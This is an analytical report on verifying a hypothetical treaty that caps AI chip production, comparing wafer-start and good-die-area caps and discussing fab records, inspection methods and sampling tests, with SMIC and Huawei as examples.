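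State A's idle capacity is the greater worry. If it could start 20,000 wafers a month when the treaty began, the area cap would leave capacity for 13,300 of them idle from the first day, and State A could triple its output by leaving the treaty. If its fabs were as fast as TSMC's, the extra chips would start to arrive in four or five months.

A wafer cap can also leave lines idle. A state with capacity for the 42,000 starts that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026 would have to leave 22,000 of them unused under a cap of 20,000. Under the area cap, though, the idle share grows as yields improve.

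The machines probably wouldn't stand idle. James reports that SMIC is raising its wafer prices during a shortage, so it would have customers for any capacity a treaty freed. State B could use its 10,000 spare starts to make about 3.8 million good phone processors a month at its new defect density. That would pay for the lines and keep their staff in practice. The lines could also be converted back to AI dies faster than if they had been shut for years.

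### Phone chips on the same line

In early 2024, Huawei slowed production of its Mate 60 phones to make more Ascend AI chips, Potkin and Zhu (2024) reported in *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, citing people familiar with the matter. Huawei was making the Ascends and its Kirin phone processors in one facility, and low yields limited how many chips it got. Two years later, the newest chips of both kinds still share a process, N+3, according to Nikkei Asia.

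This makes it hard to cap wafer starts without specifying what the wafers are for. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC could start 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected about 7,000 of them to be for AI. Suppose State B had the same mix, and a treaty limited it to 20,000 advanced wafers a month of all kinds. It could comply by making 2,000 fewer phone wafers. But it could also comply by using all 20,000 for AI, which would nearly triple its AI output, from 112,000 good dies a month to 320,000.

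State B would give up about 5 million phone processors a month if the other 15,000 wafers had all been for phones. Huawei might accept such a loss, since it slowed production of the Mate 60 just after the phone had helped it regain first place in China's smartphone market. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips.

The alternative is an allocation rule, under which State B might start 7,000 wafers for AI and 13,000 for everything else. The fab would have to declare each lot's product when it released the lot, and inspectors would need a way to check that the fab hadn't switched the lot to another design afterwards.

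Capping all advanced chips by area would be even worse than capping them by wafer. At State B's original defect density, a phone wafer has about 45,000 mm² of good dies and an AI wafer has 10,600. State B's 15,000 phone wafers would account for 90 percent of its good die area. If the treaty froze that total area, State B could switch every wafer to AI and use less than a third of its allowance.

An area cap therefore has to apply only to AI dies. These are easier to identify at wafer sort than at the start of the line, because by then the circuits are on the silicon and an inspector can see what they are. The cap would then not cover phone processors, so State B's phone makers would have no reason to oppose it.

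The treaty would still need to define an AI die. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 and found three small neural-network cores on a die of about 140 mm². Hardly anyone would want to count that as an AI chip. The MDC 810, a Huawei driver-assistance computer that contains an Ascend, is harder to classify. Potkin and Zhu report that the same bottleneck hurt production of both the MDC 810 and the phones.

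### The reward for smaller dies

State B can also double its output under a wafer cap by dividing the same circuits among smaller dies, even if its defect density stays the same. The table shows the good die area per wafer for three die sizes, calculated with the Poisson model and the defect densities implied by the two states' original yields.

| | 665 mm² dies | 400 mm² dies | 200 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|
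| State A | 31,900 mm² | 42,100 mm² | 52,500 mm² |
| State B | 10,600 mm² | 21,700 mm² | 37,700 mm² |

If State B moved from 665 to 400 mm² dies, as Huawei did between the 910C and the Ascend 950, it would get twice as much good silicon from its 20,000 wafers. State A would get only a third more from the same change. With 200 mm² dies, State B would get 3.5 times as much as with 665 mm² dies.

Smaller dies have drawbacks that limit how far a designer would shrink them. A package with 800 mm² of logic needs two dies of 400 mm² or four of 200. Some of the area on each die goes to the links between dies, and Epoch AI notes that a package with more pieces has more ways to fail. But a wafer cap would make designers accept drawbacks they would otherwise avoid, since they couldn't get more silicon by buying more wafers.

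An area cap removes most of this reward. The cap allows State B 212.8 million square millimetres of good dies a month, whatever their size. Smaller dies would still save it money, because it would need only 9,800 starts instead of 20,000. The redesign would leave about as much capacity idle as doubling the yield would.

Under either cap, designers gain by moving circuits off the advanced die. Epoch AI gives two examples from Nvidia. The company is putting the input and output circuits of its Rubin chip on separate dies, and it plans to move some memory-control logic into the memory stack. Nvidia expects the second change to free 25 percent more area on the compute die. If a treaty counted only advanced logic dies, a state could make the same change and get more computing from its allowance.

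### When the silicon counts

JP Morgan's figure of eight months to make an Ascend consists of six months from wafer start to finished chip and two for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested. At TSMC, a 7nm-class wafer takes 90 to 100 days and advanced packaging another 30 to 60. Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's total as about three months, which seems to leave out packaging. The usual explanation for SMIC's slower production is its reliance on older lithography, but 3DTested points out that TSMC's first 7nm processes used the same kind of machines and were not as slow. SMIC may have too few of these machines or a less efficient fab.

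A long production time makes the two caps very different in their first year. Suppose State B was starting 40,000 wafers a month before the treaty, with a yield of 20 percent, and each wafer spends six months in the fab. A cap on starts doesn't cover the 240,000 wafers already in progress when the treaty begins, so State B makes 640,000 good dies a month for six months and 320,000 a month after that. Its total for the first year is 5.8 million good dies.

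An area cap of 320,000 dies a month would permit only 3.8 million in that year, but State B couldn't comply by reducing its starts, because the wafers already in the fab would put it over the limit in the first month even if it started no more. It would have to scrap half of them or store them untested, unless the treaty let it offset the excess by making fewer dies later. Storing them would be worse for everyone else, since an area count doesn't include untested wafers.

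The same problem would recur on a smaller scale whenever State B misjudged its yield. If it started 20,000 wafers in January expecting a yield of 20 percent, and 25 percent of the dies passed in July, it would have 80,000 more good dies than the treaty allowed. A treaty could deduct the excess from later months, but State B would always be planning production around a yield it didn't yet know.

A fab can obey a wafer cap exactly because it chooses how many wafers to start. If State B started 20,001, its managers would have no excuse. A state that exceeded an area cap could blame unexpectedly high yield, and inspectors would have to work out whether that was true.

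The earlier warning from a start count would matter most if a state planned to withdraw from the agreement. Suppose State B has reached a yield of 40 percent and may start only 10,000 wafers a month under the area cap. Six months before it withdraws, it doubles its starts to 20,000. The 60,000 extra wafers carry about 1.9 million good dies, and none reaches wafer sort until State B has left. State B would not have exceeded its area limit, but inspectors counting starts would notice the increase in the first month.

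### Dies waiting for memory

A production cap can also leave out finished dies stored in a die bank. Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. State B would need nine months to make that many dies under a cap of 320,000 a month.

Dies from SMIC were also piling up. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each, so the shipments would contain about 1.5 million dies. Even if Huawei had used no dies from TSMC and lost a fifth of its packages in assembly, roughly 700,000 of SMIC's 2.5 million dies would have been left unused for lack of memory.

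A cap wouldn't discourage this kind of stockpiling. Unused monthly allowance expires but dies can be stored, so a state short of memory would do best to make all the dies it could. If State B could package only 100,000 dies a month, it would store the other 220,000 under either cap at its original yield. Once its yield reached 40 percent, it would store 540,000 a month under the wafer cap and still 220,000 under the area cap. When it found more memory, it could turn the stored dies into AI chips within about two months, without starting another wafer or testing another die.

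Limiting the bank requires a limit on stocks as well as production, and good die area suits this better because banked dies can go into the same account:

closing stock = opening stock + good dies from wafer sort + imported dies − dies packaged − dies destroyed

If State B packaged more dies in a year than it had tested, imported or taken from its declared stock, the extra dies must have come from an undeclared source. This comparison would reveal an undeclared purchase like Huawei's from TSMC once State B began packaging the dies. Inspectors can't reconcile a record of wafer starts with a warehouse of dies unless they also know the yield.

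### A wafer cap that falls on a schedule

Negotiators who prefer to count wafers could reduce the allowance each year to offset the yield gains they expect. If they want to hold State B to 320,000 good dies a month and expect its yield to rise steadily from 20 to 40 percent over four years, its allowance falls from 20,000 starts to 10,000. The table shows what would happen if the yield instead stayed at 20 percent or doubled in a year, two cases based on conflicting accounts of Huawei from CSIS and the Financial Times.

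| Year | Expected yield | Starts allowed a month | Good dies a month if yield stays at 20% | Good dies a month if yield reaches 40% in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 16,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 13,300 | 213,000 | 427,000 |
| 4 | 35% | 11,400 | 183,000 | 366,000 |
| 5 | 40% | 10,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

Over the five years, the fast improver makes 22 percent more dies than the negotiators intended. With a constant 20,000 starts it would have made 80 percent more than intended, so even an inaccurate schedule removes most of the excess. The state whose yield never improves makes 29 percent fewer dies than intended, and by the fifth year it is making half of what State A's negotiators promised it.

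Published forecasts differ too much to determine the schedule. Morgan Stanley forecast a 70 percent yield for 2027, at which 320,000 good dies would take 5,700 starts. Goldman Sachs's later forecast implies a yield of about 30 percent in 2027, if the yield rises steadily towards the bank's 2030 forecast, and 320,000 good dies would then take 13,300 starts. If the treaty used Morgan Stanley's figure and the yield turned out to be 30 percent, State B would make only 137,000 good dies a month.

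State B would know more about its own yield than any other negotiator, and would have good reason to argue for Goldman's forecast, because it gains from any schedule that assumes slower yield improvement than its engineers achieve. State A gains from a fast schedule for State B, and has little to fear from its own schedule because its yield can't rise much further. Both might value a fixed schedule because it keeps inspectors away from their test data.

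The treaty could instead adjust the allowance each year to match State B's actual yield. This would be more accurate, but inspectors would need the test data after all, and State B would gain by making its yield look low. It could do so by rejecting slow but usable dies during the measurement and selling them afterwards.

A schedule also has to account for die size. State B could double its good silicon in the first year by switching to 400 mm² dies, whatever yield the negotiators had assumed for 665 mm² dies. The negotiators could avoid this by scheduling defect density instead of yield, then calculating the allowance separately for each design.

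### An area cap with a ceiling on capacity

Countries that choose an area cap could also limit how many advanced wafers a state's fabs are able to start. Otherwise, a state could expand its fabs freely while staying within the area cap. If State B had capacity for the 100,000 starts a month that China reportedly wants and then left the treaty, it could make 3.2 million AI dies a month at a 40 percent yield, ten times its allowance.

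A ceiling of 20,000 starts a month for each state would prevent this. But it would favour State A, which could triple its output after leaving, while State B could only double its output. State B would probably ask for a ceiling that takes yield into account. One such ceiling would allow each state a quarter more capacity than it needs to fill its area allowance. State A could have 8,300 starts a month. State B could have 25,000 at its original yield but only 12,500 after the yield doubled, so it would have to remove machines for 7,500 of its 20,000 starts. Neither state could raise its output by more than a quarter on leaving.

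That would be the safest arrangement for the other parties, but State B would have to dismantle fabs as its engineering improved. It might hide its progress or not try to improve. A fixed ceiling at each state's existing capacity would be easier to accept and would still rule out the largest surges. Limiting actual starts as well as installed machines would catch a state that filled its lines just before withdrawing.

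A cap on either count would have to cover a whole country. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so a limit on SMIC alone would only change which company built the next production line.

The ceiling on wafer starts would also have to cover lines that make phone processors, since State B could convert them to make AI dies. If the ceiling were 12,500 starts and AI dies used 10,000 of them, State B would have 2,500 left for everything else, enough for fewer than a million phone processors a month. The area cap alone would not have restricted its phone makers.

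## Confirming how many wafers entered a line

If a treaty limits State B to 20,000 wafer starts a month, State A will want evidence that State B isn't starting 25,000. Published figures can't provide it. For example, SMIC reports its capacity every quarter, but only for the whole company.

### What SMIC publishes

In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had capacity for 1,116,800 wafers a month and used 97.3 percent of it, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). In its *Interim Report* (2026), SMIC gives wafer quantities in 8-inch equivalents and counts each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 of them, so its capacity equals about 496,000 wafers a month at 300 mm.

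SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 advanced starts a month for 2026 would be 12 percent of that total, and 20,000 starts would be 4 percent. SMIC's capacity grew by 20,300 equivalents during the quarter, enough for 9,000 advanced wafers a month, but the new machines may all have been for older chips.

SMIC's revenue doesn't settle the matter either. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the brokerage Everbright Securities, breaks it down by application, wafer size and region, but not by manufacturing process. The applications range from smartphones to industrial and automotive chips, with no category for data-centre processors. Wafers of 300 mm account for 78.9 percent of wafer revenue, but SMIC also makes older chips on them.

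A cap would count wafers when they start, but SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing the wafers it finishes by its estimated capacity for the quarter, so even a figure for the advanced lines alone might measure the wrong thing. The capacity and utilisation figures imply that SMIC finished more than 3.2 million equivalents in the quarter, while 凤凰网 reports sales of 3.03 million. Inventory or the way SMIC averages its capacity could explain the difference, but the difference equals roughly 30,000 300 mm wafers a month, which is more than State B's whole allowance.

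### Records inside the fab

A fab keeps much more detailed records than it publishes, because its engineers need them to trace defects.

| Record | Who creates it | What it proves | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot release | Planners, in the fab's production-control software | The fab authorised a lot of up to 25 wafers for a particular product | The stock of blank wafers, or a camera at the release point |
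| ID scribed on the wafer | The wafer supplier or the fab, with a laser | A particular wafer exists | The supplier's list of IDs, or the same ID on two machines at once |
| Carrier movements | The software that runs the overhead rails | A container travelled between two machines | Cameras, or sensors that detect how many wafers the container holds |
| Lithography log | Each lithography machine | The machine exposed a wafer at a given time with a given mask | The pulse counter on the machine's laser |
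| Scrap report | Engineers | The fab wrote off a wafer | The broken wafer, or a later exposure of a wafer with the same ID |
| Blank-wafer purchases | The fab's purchasing department | The largest number of new wafers the fab could have started | The supplier's invoices and customs data |

The lot release is the most direct record of a wafer start, but the fab writes it and could leave lots out. Keeping a lot hidden would be hard, because it still has to visit machines hundreds of times, and in an automated fab the same software controls each machine. State B would have to run the lot by hand or keep false records that agreed across every machine for months.

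A government might be willing to do that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars on evading a treaty. The most valuable records are therefore the ones that State B doesn't write. For example, the laser in a lithography machine wears out after a certain number of pulses, so the company that supplies replacement parts can estimate how heavily the fab uses the machine.

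There may be few outside records of this kind for SMIC. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) points out that US rules bar Americans from servicing restricted equipment in China. A fab that repairs its own machines with parts from Chinese suppliers leaves fewer records abroad.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes silicon wafers among the inputs that states could restrict. A fab can't start a wafer it doesn't have, but purchases of blank wafers are a weak check on advanced starts when a company also has many older lines, because it buys blank wafers for all of them. Suppose State B's chipmaker buys 300,000 a month. Another 5,000 advanced starts would raise its purchases by less than 2 percent, and it could attribute the increase to breakage or extra test wafers. If it bought from a domestic supplier, the invoices would come from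 another company under the same government.

Scher and Thiergart are less confident about tracking raw materials and components than about inspecting fabs. They rate tracking "Medium", estimate it would take one to three years to put in place, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

Inspectors could also make records harder to rewrite later. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry trade association SEMI, describes a digital record that follows silicon from the raw wafer to the finished device, with cryptographic checks and independent audits. Under a treaty, the fab could keep its daily logs and send inspectors only a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. If inspectors later asked to see the log for 12 March, they could use the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed since that day. In *TSMC most definitely has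 a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya writes that chip IDs are also more trustworthy when combined with records committed at manufacture. A hash can't reveal that a log was false when the fab wrote it, so inspectors would still need to count some wafers themselves.

### Counting the wafers themselves

The best place to count is where workers or robots move blank wafers from the supplier's boxes into the fab's own containers. State B's 20,000 starts a month fill 800 containers, or about 27 a day. A camera deeper in the fab would record the same containers repeatedly.

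Inspectors wouldn't have to open the containers. If they counted each one as full, with 25 wafers, they might overestimate the number of starts but couldn't underestimate it. A fab that often ran half-empty containers would want a more exact count, and could get one by letting inspectors read the sensors that detect which slots are occupied.

A camera at one release point would miss wafers released at another. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests three ways to catch a fab that under-reports its production: instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring of what the fab buys, and continuous monitoring of its perimeter and gates. To find machines hidden at a declared site, Baker would have inspectors check for secret rooms by comparing the building with its declared design.

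The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for gate monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile as it left a missile plant, but they couldn't go inside the plant.

Wafers are much easier to move than missiles. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 5,000 weigh about 640 kilograms and would fit in one truck. Inspectors at a fab would have to check ordinary deliveries, including the chemicals and spare parts that arrive every day. They would also have to check what leaves, because Baker's gate monitoring is meant to detect undeclared shipments of chips out of the fab.

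Slow production makes an inventory check more useful, because a wafer that spends three to six months in the fab can't enter and leave between two monthly inspections. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, pick containers at random from the storage racks and compare the wafer IDs with the fab's list of declared lots. If 5 percent of the containers held undeclared wafers, a random sample of 60 containers would include at least one such container 95 percent of the time.

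The inspectors would have to choose containers from the racks rather than from the fab's list, which wouldn't include undeclared lots. They would also need to watch the exits during the check, because the fab could use the overhead rails to move undeclared containers out of the area before anyone sampled it.

### A ceiling from lithography

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most chips it could produce. The number of lithography machines gives the tighter limit, because a fab can fit more machines into the same floor area but can't print wafers without lithography.

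SMIC prints its finest patterns with immersion scanners, which project the pattern through a thin layer of water. The maximum number of wafers a fab can make in a month is

wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

SMIC doesn't publish either of the last two numbers, so the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose an immersion scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs for 75 percent of a 720-hour month, making 135,000 exposures. A 7nm-class chip has roughly 80 mask layers, and older scanners can print the coarser ones. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, each scanner can support 3,375 wafers a month.

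At that rate, six scanners would be enough for State B's 20,000 starts. CSIS estimated that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, which would take about 25 scanners.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the scanners ran 90 percent of the time and each wafer needed only 30 immersion exposures, six of them could support 32,400 wafers. An inspector who wants a true maximum has to use these generous figures, and so can't rule out that the fab exceeded a cap of 20,000 by more than 50 percent. A fab with 25 scanners would have a ceiling of 135,000, which is too high to help enforce that cap.

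The ceiling is more useful for checking capacity than production. It would suit a treaty that limited the number of machines, such as one combining an area cap with a capacity ceiling, as described earlier. Inspectors can count scanners in an afternoon, and a scanner is too large and delicate to move in and out of a fab between visits.

To check actual starts, inspectors would need the scanners' exposure counts. At 40 exposures per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month need 800,000 exposures. If the scanners made a million, the extra 200,000 would be enough for 5,000 more wafers. State B might have an innocent explanation. Engineers who find a pattern out of place wash off the light-sensitive coating and expose the wafer again. Doing this for 3 percent of the 800,000 exposures would add 24,000. The other 176,000 could come from older chips, which use immersion for only a few layers. At eight immersion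 exposures per wafer, that would be enough for 22,000 older wafers.

A log that included mask IDs would let inspectors separate exposures for AI dies from exposures for older products, because each exposure uses a particular mask and each mask belongs to one chip design. Inspectors would also need to know how many times a wafer of each design goes through the scanners, which they could learn by following a few wafers from start to finish. They would have to repeat this for each new process, because a state that learned to print a layer in two exposures instead of three could make more wafers without raising its total number of exposures.

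### Which wafers count

Many of the wafers that a fab runs through its machines never become chips. Dummy wafers fill empty positions in a furnace so that heat and gas reach the other wafers evenly. Test wafers carry a single film so that engineers can measure its thickness. A fab may strip and polish these wafers and use them several times.

A treaty that counted every wafer entering the line would count all of these against State B's cap. If it exempted them, State B could label production wafers as tests. Lithography distinguishes dummy wafers from production wafers, because a dummy wafer doesn't go through 40 immersion exposures with the masks for an AI die. Experimental lots are harder to classify, since engineers often test a change on wafers that carry real products. Those wafers can yield working dies and should count toward the cap.

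Reworked wafers shouldn't count twice. They keep their ID, so the record of starts remains correct even though the exposure count rises.

A strict cap would count scrapped wafers, but State B might ask to replace those it ruins through no fault of its own. If it scrapped 4 percent of 20,000 monthly starts but reported 10 percent, it would receive 2,000 replacements instead of 800, a gain of 1,200 wafers a month. Under the draft treaty, broken AI chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Negotiators could apply the same rule to scrapped wafers, or refuse replacements and set the cap slightly higher.

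A fab that polishes old test wafers back into blanks can start more wafers than it buys, so the ledger has to include these reclaimed wafers as a source of supply.

The hardest term to define is "advanced". *Fab Whack-A-Mole* gives an example from memory chips. The 2022 US export controls covered a process used by the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The 2023 rules changed the calculation of half-pitch, a measure of how closely the features sit, and no longer covered the process, although CXMT hadn't changed it. CXMT also renamed the process from 17nm or 18.5nm to 19nm.

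A treaty that used the fab's own name for a process would invite the same thing, so it would be better to specify a physical dimension and how to measure it. Laboratories already measure such dimensions on chips they buy, as Ahmad and Wagner did with the Kirin 9030. The threshold also determines which lines need inspectors. A 14nm threshold would cover both Shanghai fabs that CSIS described, but a 7nm threshold would exclude the older one.

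### Two fabs joined by a bridge

Wafers can also move between lines. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. One fab works on advanced logic for AI chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it. The other isn't on the list and can import more equipment, because it officially makes only older chips.

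The article says the two buildings are effectively one fab for production purposes, with a continuous cleanroom. Its writers clearly believe that the fabs share machines. They base this on the layout and SMIC's incentives, without a record of what crosses the bridge, and they were arguing for stricter export controls. But a wafer cap would be vulnerable even if nothing improper had ever crossed the bridge.

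Suppose inspectors count blank wafers released into State B's advanced fab. State B could release wafers in the older fab next door, carry out the first few steps there and send them over the bridge. They wouldn't be blank when they reached the advanced line, so inspectors wouldn't count them. Just four containers a day would bring in 3,000 undeclared wafers a month. At State B's original yield of 20 percent, those wafers would supply another 48,000 good AI dies.

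State B could also move work in the other direction, finishing some wafers in the older fab to free machines in the advanced one. This is possible because the upper wiring layers of an advanced chip are coarse enough for an older line to print. A ceiling based on the advanced fab's equipment would then be too low, although no starts would be hidden. If the older fab had its own immersion scanners, inspectors would have to include them in the calculation.

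One solution is to treat connected buildings as a single fab and count every wafer released in either. State B would object, since its older chips would count toward the cap. Another solution is to count a wafer when a scanner in either building first prints a feature finer than the treaty's threshold. In modern chips, the transistors are built on narrow ridges of silicon called fins, which the fab patterns early in production. A count at that point would exclude dummy wafers and older chips, and would include wafers that began next door. It would give State A slightly less warning than a count of blank wafers, but it would still come months before the dies reached wafer sort.

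The second method requires access to the scanner logs, which reveal much more than a camera at the release point would. A camera on the bridge would be a compromise. It would show how many containers crossed, and State B would have to explain them.

This kind of evasion is possible without a bridge, because trucks can carry containers of wafers across a street. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that Pengjin, an unlisted company in Huawei's network, was building a cleanroom across the street from the listed chipmaker PXW. It also warns that a company can deliver machines to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. A treaty would therefore need to monitor the whole neighbourhood of an advanced fab.

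### How feasible inspection is

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that inspectors visit chip fabs, either periodically or continuously, to determine how many chips they make. They identified concealed manufacturing capability as the main way to evade such inspections. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as "High", their top rating, and estimated that these measures would take less than a year to design and implement. The measures would include human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and would check whether a fab has the capacity it claims.

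The "high" rating means only that the writers know of no major technological obstacle, and it assumes worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. They rated inspection in general and did not assess whether it could distinguish 20,000 wafer starts from 21,000.

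The technology seems to exist, since everything described here relies on cameras, sensors and software that fabs already use or could buy. Nuclear inspectors run similar systems at a much larger scale. According to the draft treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. The draft would start monitoring at fabrication and halt AI chip production at any plant where tracking wasn't feasible. That would give states a strong reason to let inspectors in.

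The nuclear record is encouraging for declared sites but less so for undeclared ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

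Inspectors of chip factories would probably need the same help, although a secret advanced fab is harder to build than many secret laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this protection weakens as a treaty covers less powerful chips, because simpler fabs are easier to hide. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well. As a starting point, inspectors could compare a state's declaration with commercial data. The OECD's *The chip landscape* uses a quarterly database from SEMI that aims to list every wafer fab in the world, with each fab's location, volume, technical capabilities and expansion plans. However, some of that data might come from the fabs' owners.

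### What the fab would have to reveal

The political difficulty is greater. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

How much confidential information a chipmaker must reveal depends on which records inspectors see. A monthly total of starts reveals little that analysts don't already try to estimate. Lot releases by product would reveal how many chips each customer had ordered. Scanner logs are the most sensitive, because a rival's engineers could learn from them how many exposures each layer needs and perhaps how often those exposures fail. A competitor would want to know, for example, how SMIC makes 7nm-class chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography.

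Even a simple sensor can be a security risk. *A Fly on the Wall* (2024) examines how someone could eavesdrop through a cleanroom's pressure sensors. A fab's security staff would have reason to distrust any device that foreign inspectors asked to install, even one that only counted containers.

Visitors also risk contaminating the production line. The same paper puts the combined losses from past contamination incidents at Samsung and TSMC at more than $1 billion. This risk is a reason to count closed containers, using fixed cameras where possible.

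China would also worry about what inspectors could learn inside SMIC's fabs, a concern the verification papers don't address. Inspectors would see which foreign machines SMIC uses, including the American tools it reportedly bought from other Chinese companies, and where its spare parts come from. If US officials received that information through a treaty, they could use it to tighten sanctions. China would probably demand a ban on such use, but might not trust the United States to respect it.

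Limited access would reduce these drawbacks. Wasil and colleagues accept that inspectors may see enough to check compliance but not enough to learn trade secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes using neutral third parties and sharing data in ways that protect privacy. The paper is about checking chips for hidden modifications, but its approach would also suit a wafer count. Engineers from a country without an advanced chip industry could examine the scanner logs inside the fab and report only the number of advanced wafers started. This would require State A to trust the engineers' competence and State B to trust their discretion.

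## Confirming how many dies passed test

State B's 20,000 wafer starts a month carry 1.6 million die sites. An area cap depends on how many of those dies work, and nobody can tell a working die from a defective one by looking. Inspectors would have to rely on electrical tests that State B's own companies design and run.

### Records from the test floor

Wafer sort produces a wafer map, a file that assigns a bin to every die site. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) lists other data from this stage: the device, lot and wafer IDs, the wafer's orientation, and functional and delay test results. At the next step, the sawing machine logs its blade speed, temperature and water flow, which gives inspectors some evidence of when it was cutting wafers.

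Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that detailed reporting forces a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. If State B's yield is 30 percent and it declares 20 percent, it has to relabel eight good dies on an average wafer as failures. Real failures cluster and are common near the rim, so relabelling dies at random would leave too many isolated failures in the middle of the wafer. Checking for this pattern takes little work, but it isn't conclusive, because a careful forger would pick dies next to real failures.

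Other firms often hold the records of later steps, such as packaging and testing. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) describes an unusually open case, a chip for a particle detector at CERN. GlobalFoundries made the wafers, the research company IMEC handled packaging, and the project developed a special facility to test about 80,000 chips from volume production.

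The project ordered 27 wafers and expected about 3,500 chips from each, or 94,500 in all. An early run supplied about 10,000 chips, which brings the total to about 90,000. If the early run was part of the same order, the two totals differ by about 5 percent. Rounding could explain the difference, but a treaty would need exact counts, because 5 percent of State B's die sites is 80,000 a month.

A packaging firm's receipts can expose a false wafer map, because they are used in the die-bank account described earlier. This check is strongest when the packager and the fab are in different countries, because a packager that answers to the same government as the fab could keep false records that match the fab's.

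### Why "passed" is harder to measure than area

Every die of a given design has the same area, so inspectors need to measure it only once. If the 665 mm² die were square, each side would be about 25.8 mm. An error of 0.05 mm in both length and width would change the measured area by 0.4 percent.

Whether a die passed depends on the test program, which specifies the electrical patterns applied to the die, the voltage, temperature and clock speed at which it must respond correctly, and limits on quantities such as power consumption. The chip's designer normally sets these limits because it knows what the circuits should do and what its customers will accept. It keeps them secret because a competitor could use them to infer how close the chip runs to failure.

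Physicists have less reason for secrecy. *Characterization of the FE-I4B pixel readout chip production run* (2013) describes the wafer test for another CERN detector chip. A chip was good enough for the detector if no more than 53 of its pixels, or 0.2 percent, failed any one test. The program also checked properties of the whole chip, such as power consumption and average noise, and used the number of bad pixels in each column to identify lower-grade chips. A limit of 10 or 100 pixels could have changed the yield from the same wafers.

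Huawei could similarly lower its declared yield without falsifying any measurements. If 30 percent of its dies work at 1.6 gigahertz but only 20 percent work at 1.8, it can set the minimum passing speed at 1.8 and truthfully report that 20 percent passed.

### How many dies to test

If State B declares a yield of 20 percent when the truth is 30, it hides 160,000 good dies a month. Inspectors could catch this by testing dies from a random selection of sites. The number they need is approximately

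n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the declared yield, p₁ is the suspected true yield, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. For 20 and 30 percent, n is about 200. An honest state would have about 40 good dies in such a sample, and the cheating state would have about 60. If inspectors raise the alarm at 50 or more, they will wrongly accuse an honest state about 5 percent of the time and miss the cheating state about 5 percent of the time.

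A false alarm rate of 5 percent is too high for a test that inspectors repeat every month, because an honest state would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false accusation each year. The IAEA generally sets its rate at about 1 percent. Achieving that rate here would require about 280 dies.

Clustered defects don't affect these numbers if inspectors pick each die at random from a different wafer. Testing all 80 dies on one wafer is more convenient, but dies on the same wafer tend to be good or bad together. In the earlier example of clustering, half the wafers had a yield of 42 percent and half had 7 percent. If State B's wafers varied that much, inspectors would need to test about 35 whole wafers, or 2,800 dies, to distinguish a 20 percent yield from a 30 percent yield as reliably as they could with 200 dies from different wafers.

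The wafer maps make a much smaller sample possible, because they identify the dies that State B claims are bad. In this case, one in eight of the declared failures actually works. Inspectors can ignore the declared passes and test only failures. The IAEA uses a formula for this kind of search:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones among them, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the false ones. With 1,280,000 declared failures, 160,000 of them false, and a 5 percent chance of missing all the false ones, the sample size n is 24.

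| True yield when State B declares 20% | Good dies hidden a month | Sample drawn from all die sites | Sample drawn from declared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 160,000 | 200 | 24 |
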